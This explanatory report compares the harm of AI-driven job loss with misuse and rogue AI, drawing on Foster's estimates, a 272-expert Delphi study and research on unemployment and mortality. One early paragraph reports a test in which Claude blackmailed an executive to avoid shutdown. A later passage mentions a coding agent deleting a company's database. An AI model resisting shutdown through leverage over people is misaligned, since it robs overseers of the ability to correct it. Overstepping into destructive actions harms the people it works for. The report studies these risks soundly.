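# Economic disruption from advanced AI: how its harm compares with misuse and rogue AI, and how timing changes it

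## The claim and the three kinds of harm it compares

Economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) means large, fast losses of jobs, wages or businesses that AI causes without anyone intending harm. Some economists and AI researchers argue that it could do as much damage as misuse and rogue AI, the two dangers that AI safety research has mostly studied. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks. A rogue AI is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer control.

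All three kinds of harm have real but small examples. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research showing that weekly postings for online writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with postings for manual work after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Image generators cut postings for image work by 17%. The harm to freelancers was unintended and happened because clients had found a cheaper option.

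On misuse, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design harmless drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were molecular designs, not usable weapons. Actual misuse is further along in hacking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

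The rogue AI example also comes from a test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down. The testers never lost control, so the episode fits only the first half of the definition. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in the relevant skills.

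The comparison also depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AGI is a level of ability, not a harm, but each of the three dangers grows as AI approaches it. As an example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as we do. The blogger thezvi quotes this example at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

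### How automation removes work, and how work has come back

A job consists of tasks, and an employer has a reason to automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Competitors then have to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while everyone else buys industrial ones. If the automated tasks made up most of someone's job, the job disappears too, which economists call displacement.

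In the past, cheaper goods have created some work to replace what was lost. Suppose software lets a translator finish twice as many pages a day, and the price of a page halves. If customers then order twice as many pages, every translator stays employed. If they order only 50% more, a quarter of the translators lose their jobs, but customers also spend less on translation than before. They can spend the savings on something else, which creates work for the people who produce it.

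Automation has also brought new tasks. In 2019 work that Hazra and colleagues cite, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that automation generally introduces tasks at which people have the advantage over machines. Programming, for example, did not exist as an occupation before there were computers.

Neither mechanism is guaranteed to help. Brookings, the Washington think tank, points to "so-so technology" such as self-service checkouts, which eliminate jobs but barely raise productivity, so the savings create little demand elsewhere. Brookings also notes that the Industrial Revolution made workers poorer at first, and that workers' collective struggle helped spread its gains. The historical record therefore supports the view that work returns eventually, but it gives much less reason for optimism about the people who lose their jobs first.

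AI could weaken both mechanisms if it becomes good enough. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a human-level AI agent could by definition do the new tasks too. It could also work around the clock, in as many copies as its owner could afford to run. Customers would still spend the money they saved, but on things that AI also produced. Amodei similarly argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may substitute for human thinking more generally than earlier machines did, and may change the economy faster.

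The main point in dispute is therefore whether people keep an advantage at something employers will pay for, and economists have not settled it. In a Wall Street Journal survey from around June 2026, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that mass unemployment is not a consensus forecast.

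### The claim in its most explicit form

Alexander Dean Foster set out the whole argument in a 2024 post, *Labor Participation is a High-Priority AI Alignment Risk*. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists the post in its index. Foster came to the subject from hedge-fund modelling and software development, and tells readers he is not a traditional research economist.

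Foster's first premise is that AI will raise productivity, displace workers and lower the share of people who work. He accepts that new jobs may eventually offset the losses, but says the shock could still last for years. His second premise is that sustained mass unemployment destabilises politics and the economy, and weakens the institutions that would have to respond if an AI system became dangerous. It also reduces funding for safety research and social programmes, concentrates wealth and corporate power, and, by his estimate, kills millions of people. He concludes that the public debate on alignment should give the economics of AI and labour as much attention as it gives catastrophic and existential risks.

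Foster also thinks that over the next couple of decades, mass job displacement is likelier than a major acute catastrophe, and a catastrophe is likelier than human extinction. He puts the chance of sustained unemployment of roughly 20 percent or more within 20 years at 30 to 50 percent. He thinks an acute catastrophe, such as an AI-related war that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people, is about a tenth as likely, and extinction about a tenth as likely again. That works out to 3 to 5 percent for the catastrophe and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for extinction.

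Foster presents these numbers as personal estimates, and they should be treated as such because no model produces them. The main evidence for the first is exposure studies, including an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI puts 40% of jobs worldwide at risk. These studies identify jobs with tasks that AI could affect, but they don't predict how many of those jobs employers will cut or how many new ones will appear. Foster concedes that he has far better evidence that mass unemployment kills than that AI will cause it. One commenter who had worked on exposure estimates called forecasts of this kind "wild guesstimates".

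Foster's 30 to 50 percent estimate has two further problems. First, he thinks mass unemployment is likely partly because a technological depression might happen regardless of AI, which may well be true but does not count as harm from AI. Second, he means "real" unemployment, a broader measure than the official rate, because he wants to include people who have given up looking for work. That choice is defensible, but he justifies it by wrongly claiming that official figures cover only people who receive benefits. The US rate comes from a household survey that counts jobless people who are looking for work, with or without benefits. Anyone who uses his 20% threshold needs to say which measure they mean.

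The ranking is easier to accept than the numbers, because mass displacement needs no attacker or technical failure, only many employers making ordinary decisions about cost. But the ranking compares a bad event with a much worse one, and milder disasters are usually more likely. Even if the ranking is correct, most of the expected harm could still come from the rarer events. Foster recognizes this and tries to account for it by multiplying probabilities by death tolls.

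Other writers make narrower or stronger claims that are easy to confuse with his. Hazra and colleagues argue that disruption of work may be "the greatest immediate risk", which leaves open whether it is the worst risk overall. A blog post by jesswhittles, *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, makes the stronger claim that job loss could lead to humanity losing its power altogether.

### Where other accounts of AI risk put job loss

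Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use covers intentional harm. The AI race covers competitive pressure that pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control. Organisational risks cover accidents, and rogue AIs concern the problem of controlling something more intelligent than its makers. Misuse and rogue AI each have their own category, but mass unemployment is discussed under the AI race, as a result of companies replacing their staff because their competitors will.

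The three authors consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could not recover, so this is not a low ranking. But the outcome they fear from an automated economy is that people gradually become dependent on AI, which could happen even if society provided generously for everyone out of work. Unemployment is a step toward that dependence, and they don't estimate the harm it would do on its own.

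Economic harm is more prominent in later lists. In January 2026 Amodei named economic disruption as one of his five main worries. He described it as something that could still go wrong even if the "country of geniuses" threatened nobody and simply took part in the world economy. Bengio and colleagues class labour-market effects as systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society.

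| | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Amodei's list, quoted by thezvi, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power | Malicious use |
| Rogue AI | Rogue AIs | Autonomy risks | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Economic disruption | AI race (automated economy) | Economic disruption | Systemic risks (labour market impacts) |

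None of these lists measures the three harms in a common unit. Amodei comes closest to giving comparable numbers, but one counts jobs and the other counts casualties. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he sees a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, concern about economic disruption from AI received its most prominent backing so far, a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, where he leads economic research (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI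 and the Economy*).

More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days the total was approaching 2,000. The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics now and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's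 *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release for the launch, Korinek says that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

The statement does not support the claim that economic harm rivals misuse or rogue AI. It mentions neither of them and ranks nothing. It describes what "may" or "could" happen, without giving probabilities. An economist who expects no net job loss could honestly sign it, so it is compatible with the Wall Street Journal survey of a month earlier. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributed the statement's broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague".

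Even so, it drew objections. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea of policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed, replied that the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first. The two disagree about whether governments can improve on the default path. Neither discussed how bad that path would be compared with an engineered pandemic.

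### Three questions to keep apart

Judging the claim requires deciding how bad each harm would be, how likely it is, and how much it matters when and how fast it happens. Much of the disagreement comes from answering one of these questions and treating that as an answer to another. For instance, Foster's ranking is about likelihood, and the July statement is mostly about speed.

In a hypothetical country of 200 million people, 100 million are workers and 1.8 million people die in an ordinary year. Foster's threshold of 20% unemployment would mean 20 million people out of work, some of whom would have been jobless even without AI. A 1% rise in deaths would mean 18,000 more a year. A pandemic that killed 1% of the population would kill 2 million people, more than die there in an ordinary year. These figures measure severity and don't depend on how likely each event is.

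The harm also depends on timing. If AI displaces 20 million workers over twenty years, the country has to find new work or support for one million people a year, compared with ten million a year if it happens over two years. The starting date determines how long the country has to prepare. Foster's window runs to about 2044, while Amodei's ends in 2031.

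## Choosing one scale for deaths, losses and permanent damage

Mass unemployment can ruin millions of lives while killing relatively few people, whereas a pandemic can kill millions and leave an economy that recovers within a few years. Which is worse depends on how harm is measured. People who argue about AI use at least four measures: deaths, money, the loss of rights or self-government, and permanence (whether later generations could undo the damage). The ranking of economic disruption, misuse and rogue AI changes with the measure.

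### Deaths

Deaths are the easiest unit to compare, since all three harms can cause them. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill, which gives its expected deaths. Foster does this in his 2024 post, where he sets a 50% chance of 50 million deaths in the near term against a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths later on:

- 0.5 × 50 million = 25 million expected deaths
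- 0.005 × 5 billion = 25 million expected deaths

He concludes that the first deserves at least as much attention as the second. Scaled to the hypothetical country of 200 million, the first event would kill about 1.2 million people, or two-thirds of the number who die there in an ordinary year. The second would kill about 120 million and leave 80 million survivors. The expected toll is about 600,000 for each event.

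The tie depends on which of his numbers Foster uses. His range for mass unemployment starts at 30%, which would give 15 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, not 5 billion. At his estimate of 0.3 to 0.5%, that comes to between 25 and 41 million expected deaths, which is as many as mass unemployment or more. His middle category, an acute catastrophe, has far fewer expected deaths than either. A 5% chance of a war that kills 5 million people gives only 250,000. To reach 25 million at that probability, the event would have to kill 500 million people, which is why arguments about misuse concentrate on engineered pandemics.

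Uncertainty about probability matters more for the rare disaster than for the common harm, because a 50% estimate can be too low by at most a factor of two, while a 0.5% estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. An analyst who thinks 0.05% and 5% are equally likely to be right would use the average, about 2.5%, which raises the expected deaths from Foster's rare disaster from 25 million to 126 million. A sceptic who is confident in 0.05% would expect 2.5 million. These estimates differ fiftyfold, yet both are defensible, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement. Any claim that a common harm and a very rare one are equal in expected deaths therefore depends heavily on the probability chosen for the rare one.

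### Money

Money is an ambiguous unit for economic disruption, because the same change can be a large harm when measured by workers' losses and a gain when measured by output. When an employer replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year, the worker loses $50,000 a year, while the employer or its customers save $40,000. National output need not fall, and it will rise if the worker finds another job.

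In the hypothetical country, 20 million displaced workers at that salary would lose $1 trillion in a year, and the economy could still grow. Such totals also don't reflect that losing a salary hurts a family with no savings much more than losing the same sum hurts a shareholder.

Misuse and rogue AI pose the reverse problem, because financial losses leave out most of their harm unless we assign a dollar value to lives. US regulators routinely do this, using somewhat more than $10 million for each death that a rule prevents. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would count as $10 trillion, and the $1 trillion in lost pay would count as 100,000 deaths. Many people find this conversion distasteful, but anyone who puts deaths and dollars on the same scale is using a conversion rate, even if they don't state it.

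### Rights and self-government

A coup that killed nobody and left the economy growing would score zero on both of those scales. An analyst could instead count the years that people spend under the new regime. Ten years of dictatorship in the hypothetical country would come to 2 billion person-years. But there is no accepted rate for converting person-years into deaths or dollars, and the total depends heavily on whether the regime lasts ten years or forever.

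This unit tends to give more weight to misuse and rogue AI than to job loss. Someone who uses AI to seize power takes away self-government directly, and so does an AI system that people can no longer control. Job loss would take it away only after several more steps, such as the owners of AI gaining wealth, then political influence, and then using that influence to exclude everyone else. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is less likely than any single step.

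### Permanence

The strictest criterion is whether a harm is an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or an inescapable worldwide dictatorship. Fifty million deaths would be horrific but would not meet this criterion. The Second World War killed more people than that, and the world's population soon began growing again.

People who prioritize existential risk usually do so because they count future generations. About 130 million people are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives. A 0.5% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 650 million lives, 26 times Foster's figure. His rare disaster leaves over 3 billion people alive, so it would be worse than the unemployment case mainly if the survivors failed to recover. If one such disaster in ten led to extinction, the expected loss would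 be 65 million future lives on top of the 25 million deaths.

Many people reject this reasoning. Some think nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and the tie at 25 million stands. Others think harms should count for less the later they occur. With a discount of 2% a year, 130 million births a year, continuing forever, count as 6.5 billion lives (130 million divided by 0.02). A 0.5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 32.5 million lives, close to the figure for present deaths alone.

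A death in 2150 doesn't seem less bad merely because of its date, which is a problem for discounting. A better reason to discount is that humanity might die out from some other cause first. But if that background risk is 0.1% a year, the future still counts as 130 billion lives, the same as under the thousand-year assumption. Population ethics has no agreed answer on how to weigh future lives, but a government that funds 30-year infrastructure and not 1,000-year infrastructure has implicitly taken a position.

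Permanence matters even to people who ignore future generations, because a reversible harm leaves time to correct mistakes. A country with 20 million people out of work can try a jobs programme, drop it if it fails and try another. If one works after five years, the country has lost 100 million years of work, compared with 800 million if the problem had lasted forty. Extinction leaves no chance to try again, which is a good argument for spending early to prevent irreversible harms, even when reversible ones have the same expected deaths.

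But a country's recovery does not help the workers who died or never worked again, and a government that could reverse a harm may not choose to. Economic harm might also become permanent, as jesswhittles argues. If an unemployment crisis has a 50% chance of happening, and 1% of such crises end with humanity losing its power for good, this route alone adds a 0.5% chance of permanent catastrophe, the same as Foster's rare disaster.

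For most decisions, the best single scale is probably deaths within a stated period, with lost income and lost years of work reported alongside it. The chance of a permanent outcome belongs in a separate column, because if it were combined with the death toll, the result would depend mainly on the least certain number.

### What 272 experts judged

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research lab and the University of Queensland, is the most direct attempt to put the three harms on one scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three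 substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

The study covered 24 risks, using a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

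A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The results for the closest matches to misuse, economic disruption and rogue AI were as follows.

| Risk in the study | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
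| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Probably between 11% and 19% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

Only the weapons row has an exact business-as-usual figure and interval in the paper's main table, which covers the five risks with the highest average severity. The misalignment figure comes from Saeri and colleagues' statement that mitigations lowered it by eight points to 9%. The range for unemployment is inferred from their description of the largest reductions as eight to ten points. They don't include unemployment among these, so its figure probably fell by eight points or less.

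Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and no risk fell below 5% even with mitigations. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, had the highest figure in the main table at 21.5%. With mitigations, it fell to 12%, power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%, and environmental harm stayed at 12%.

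In a separate question, all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Unemployment did not make the top five. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and the information, finance and national security sectors the most exposed. They assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

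Mitigations appear to help less against unemployment than against the other two harms. One expert called inequality "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and a safety test on an AI model will not stop an employer from using it to cut staff. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger reductions for the other two harms may partly reflect higher starting points, which leave more room to fall. Their study design can't distinguish that effect from a real difference in how easily the risks can be reduced.

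### Testing the near-parity

The figures of 12%, 11% and 9% are weaker support than they first appear for placing economic disruption beside misuse and rogue AI, mainly because of what counted as a "catastrophe". MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest severity level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm, so a financial loss could make an event catastrophic even if nobody died.

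One of the experts calculated that a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in pay if they spent a year out of work. The expert objected that this would count as catastrophic harm even though it could happen in a "benign or flourishing" future. A million people is well under 1% of US workers, and $100 billion of lost output would be about a third of 1% of the US economy's roughly $30 trillion a year. In the hypothetical country, where average pay is $50,000, lost pay would reach $100 billion if 2 million people were out of work for a year, a tenth of the number in Foster's 20% scenario.

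Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equal harms values each death at $100,000, about a hundredth of the figure US regulators use. The 11% estimate for unemployment could therefore refer to a very bad recession for one profession, and does not mean an 11% chance of a million deaths.

The same objection applies to the other two figures. In a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A cyberattack could also cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so an unknown part of the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks may be financial too. Correcting the scale would probably widen the gap between misuse and unemployment, since bioweapons can kill a million people much more directly than layoffs can, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

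Other flaws may have led the study to understate the harm from unemployment. The study suggests that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which could have led the experts to underrate the latter. Its scale puts a permanent authoritarian regime at the same level as 1 million deaths, but it concedes that the harm might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million. If so, a 1% chance of such a regime would outweigh a 50% chance of a million deaths.

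The study's categories also only roughly match economic disruption, misuse and rogue AI. "Inequality and unemployment" includes worse working conditions and exploitative dependence on employers, so it is broader than the sudden loss of jobs. "Weapons and cyberattacks" leaves out fraud and disinformation, which the study lists separately, but includes autonomous weapons that armies use deliberately. One expert's example of misalignment was a coding agent that deleted a company's database, a mistake that falls far short of a rogue AI. Some of what people fear from rogue AI, such as systems that copy themselves, comes under "dangerous capabilities".

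A difference of one to three points would mean little even without these problems. The interval for weapons under business as usual is 12 points wide, and a largely different group of specialists rated each risk. If each group worries most about its own subject, similar scores may reflect similar levels of concern more than similar levels of danger.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies", and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The experts they surveyed specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They defined "pragmatic mitigations" so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies. They also caution against combining the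 18 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the risks are probably correlated.

"We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told MIT Sloan's Kristin Burnham for her article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

The public summary goes further than these cautions allow. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The frameworks it cites for this are dam safety guidelines, where the catastrophe is a flood that kills people downstream. That standard makes sense for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it is much harder to apply when a million unemployed engineers would also count as a catastrophe.

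The study shows that many people who work on AI risk consider unemployment a serious danger within five years and doubt that ordinary policy will do much about it. It is weak evidence on whether unemployment would be as harmful as misuse or rogue AI.

### Forecasts with a higher threshold

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a far stricter definition, under which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Its participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 on this kind of definition ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Even the top of that range is about a fiftieth of the Delphi panel's 17% for misalignment under business as usual. The estimates are compatible because an event that kills a million people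 or costs $100 billion should be much more likely than one that kills 800 million.

Saeri and colleagues quote the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median among AI specialists, while the median among superforecasters was under 0.5%. Specialists know more about the technology but may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so neither group has shown that it can forecast extinction.

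These estimates cover AI catastrophes of every kind, so they don't separate misuse from rogue AI. They also predate the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters who had seen the progress since then might well give higher numbers, so these estimates are better treated as a historical baseline than as current odds.

The Delphi study describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is only modest reassurance, because the question also accepts either deaths or money, its death threshold is a thousand times lower, and a figure within an order of magnitude of 12% could be as low as 1.2%.

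The tournament's numbers allow a rough comparison in expected deaths. A 0.01 to 0.35% chance of at least 800 million deaths comes to between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths, or more if the catastrophe killed more than that minimum. An unemployment crisis with an 11% chance would have the same expected toll if it killed between about 700,000 and 25 million people worldwide by 2030. In the hypothetical country, the equivalent would be about 18,000 to 620,000 deaths, or between 1% and a third of the deaths in an ordinary year.

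## Estimating deaths and lasting hardship from job loss

The highest estimates of deaths from unemployment go back to Harvey Brenner, a public health researcher. In 1979 he told a committee of the US Congress that when the unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, total deaths rise by about 2%. Foster builds on that figure in his 2024 post and expects 37,000 to 48,000 extra American deaths a year for each point, more than a million a year if real unemployment stays above 20%, and more than 100 million worldwide if it stays above 30% for more than a few years.

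Foster doesn't show how he calculated the 100 million, but Brenner's rate can produce a total that large. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, and global unemployment is around 5%. A rise to 30% would be 25 points. At 2% more deaths per point, annual deaths would increase by half, or 30 million, and the additional deaths would pass 100 million during the fourth year. The claim that job loss could kill as many people as a war or a pandemic therefore depends heavily on the 2% being right.

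### Brenner's method and its critics

Brenner used yearly national unemployment and death rates to estimate how deaths changed in the years after unemployment rose. Allowing for a delay makes sense because heart disease takes time to kill people. But the researcher has to choose how long the delay lasts, how the effect builds up and fades, and which other causes of death to include. With only a few dozen yearly observations, different choices can produce very different answers.

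Coincidences are another problem. US unemployment fell sharply at the end of the Great Depression, at about the time antibiotics came into wide use. Deaths fell too, and a regression that leaves out antibiotics will overstate how much of that drop came from lower unemployment.

Wagstaff (1985), in *Time series analysis of the relationship between unemployment and mortality*, surveyed econometricians' attempts to check and repeat Brenner's studies. He concluded that they do not provide convincing evidence that unemployment causes premature deaths. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Foster's description of the evidence as "highly conclusive", though it does not show that unemployment is harmless.

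Foster's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. An extra 37,000 to 48,000 deaths is about 2% of the US total in Brenner's day, when roughly 2 million Americans died each year. About 3 million die each year now, so 2% would be about 60,000.

### Deaths usually fall in recessions

In *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?* (2000), the economist Christopher Ruhm avoided the antibiotics problem by comparing US states with one another. He looked at whether deaths in a state rose or fell when its economy did worse than usual, relative to the other states in the same year. A new drug that reaches every state at once can't create a false link in this comparison. Using data from 1972 to 1991, he found that total deaths fell when the economy weakened, as did deaths from every one of the ten causes he examined except suicide.

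Ruhm later used data from 1976 to 2009 and reported in *Recessions are Healthy No More* that total mortality, which had once fallen strongly in bad times, had become essentially unrelated to the economy. He also warned that studies covering less than 15 or 20 years are likely to measure the relationship poorly.

Findings from other countries mostly resemble his first results. *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* reports that deaths fall by 0.41% for men and 0.25% for women with each extra percentage point of unemployment. *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality* lists similar findings for Germany, Norway, and England and Wales, but not for France, and conflicting findings for Sweden.

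The best recent evidence comes from the recession of 2007 to 2009. In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) divided the United States into 741 local labour markets and compared those where unemployment rose a lot with those where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate. The reduction lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less precise.

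When Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, half predicted that the recession had increased mortality and only 27% predicted a decrease.

Deaths could seem to fall in hard-hit places if people moved away and the population statistics didn't fully record it. To check for this, the researchers used the records of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and assigned everyone to the place where they lived in 2003. The estimated fall shrank from 0.51% to 0.37% per point.

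About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had a job to lose. Unemployed people exercising more or drinking less is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, and the study found little direct evidence of either. Cleaner air is a better explanation. Places with deeper recessions had larger drops in pollution, which could account for at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it.

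These local comparisons can't detect harm that a recession does everywhere at once, such as a general loss of hope or the effects of a stock market crash. They also provide little evidence about people who were starting their careers. Finkelstein and colleagues point to research by Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter, who found higher long-run mortality among people who entered the labour market during a recession at ages 16 to 22.

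Not every study finds that deaths fall. *Unemployment and Mortality* followed more than 16,000 Americans, with starting years from 1984 to 1993. Among working-age men, a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment raised the chance of dying within a year by 6%. The study found little or no such relationship for women or the elderly.

UHERO, the University of Hawaii's economic research organisation, translates this into 24 more deaths per 100,000 people, or about 360 deaths among American men aged 30 to 60. The second number looks far too low, because UHERO multiplied the extra risk by the 1.5 million people who become unemployed when the unemployment rate rises by a percentage point. The study measured the risk for working-age men in general, including those who kept their jobs. Applying it to the roughly 60 million American men in that age range would give more than 14,000 deaths.

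### What happens to the people who lose their jobs

A recession's death toll includes retirees, children and people who kept their jobs, so researchers have to follow individual workers to learn how job loss affects them.

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied how job loss affected mortality among men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. They matched about 21,600 workers, a third of them displaced, to death records up to 2006.

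In the year after they lost their jobs, these men died at a rate 50 to 100% higher than expected. The gap narrowed with time, but 20 years later it was still 10 to 15%. Over the whole period, this averaged about 1.2 extra deaths a year per 1,000 displaced men. If the higher risk lasted until death, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life.

Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether employers laying off their sickest workers first could explain their result. They compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, and mortality still rose by about the amount their main estimate predicted.

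It is less certain how far the result generalises. The men studied had stable jobs, many of them in steel and other heavy industry, during a severe regional recession, and lived in a country where losing a job can mean losing health insurance. European studies disagree. One found excess deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while another found none in Finland.

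The loss of income also lasts for many years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings over the long term. The losses began before the workers left and varied only slightly with age and sex.

Most of these people found work again, but it paid less. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) traces the losses in Washington State after the 2007 to 2009 recession mainly to hourly wages, which dropped when people lost their jobs and recovered slowly. The official unemployment rate doesn't count this harm, because a former steelworker who now stocks shelves is employed.

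Lower earnings may also explain many of the later deaths. In the Pennsylvania data, men whose earnings fell further had larger increases in mortality. Once Sullivan and von Wachter accounted for the change in earnings, job loss had no significant separate effect on mortality. They do not call this proof, since depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life.

### Ten points more unemployment

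If unemployment rose by 10 points in the hypothetical country, 10 million workers would lose their jobs. At Brenner's rate, deaths would rise by 20% from the usual 1.8 million a year, or by 360,000. At the rate from the 2007 to 2009 recession, they would fall by 5%, or 90,000.

| Source of the rate | Whom it covers | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brenner | Everyone | 360,000 more |
| *Unemployment and Mortality* | About 40 million men aged 30 to 60 | 96,000 more |
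| Sullivan and von Wachter | The 10 million displaced workers | 12,000 more |
| *Recessions are Healthy No More* | Everyone | About zero |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Everyone | 90,000 fewer |

The last row and the Pennsylvania row can both be true. If 12,000 more displaced workers die while total deaths fall by 90,000, then 102,000 fewer people die in the rest of the population. Most of the people spared would be old people with heart disease who breathe cleaner air. Displaced workers have little effect on the total because most are at an age when few people die. At the Pennsylvania men's typical rate of 4 deaths per 1,000, only 40,000 of the 10 million would die in an ordinary year. Even if their death rate doubled, the national total would rise by just over 2%.

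This also makes Brenner's figure hard to believe. For displaced workers alone to account for 360,000 extra deaths, their death rate would have to rise tenfold, and Sullivan and von Wachter found at most a doubling, which didn't last. So for the figure to be right, most of the deaths would have to occur among people who had not lost a job. That could happen if hospitals closed or families fell apart, but the evidence that deaths fall during recessions is clearest for retirees.

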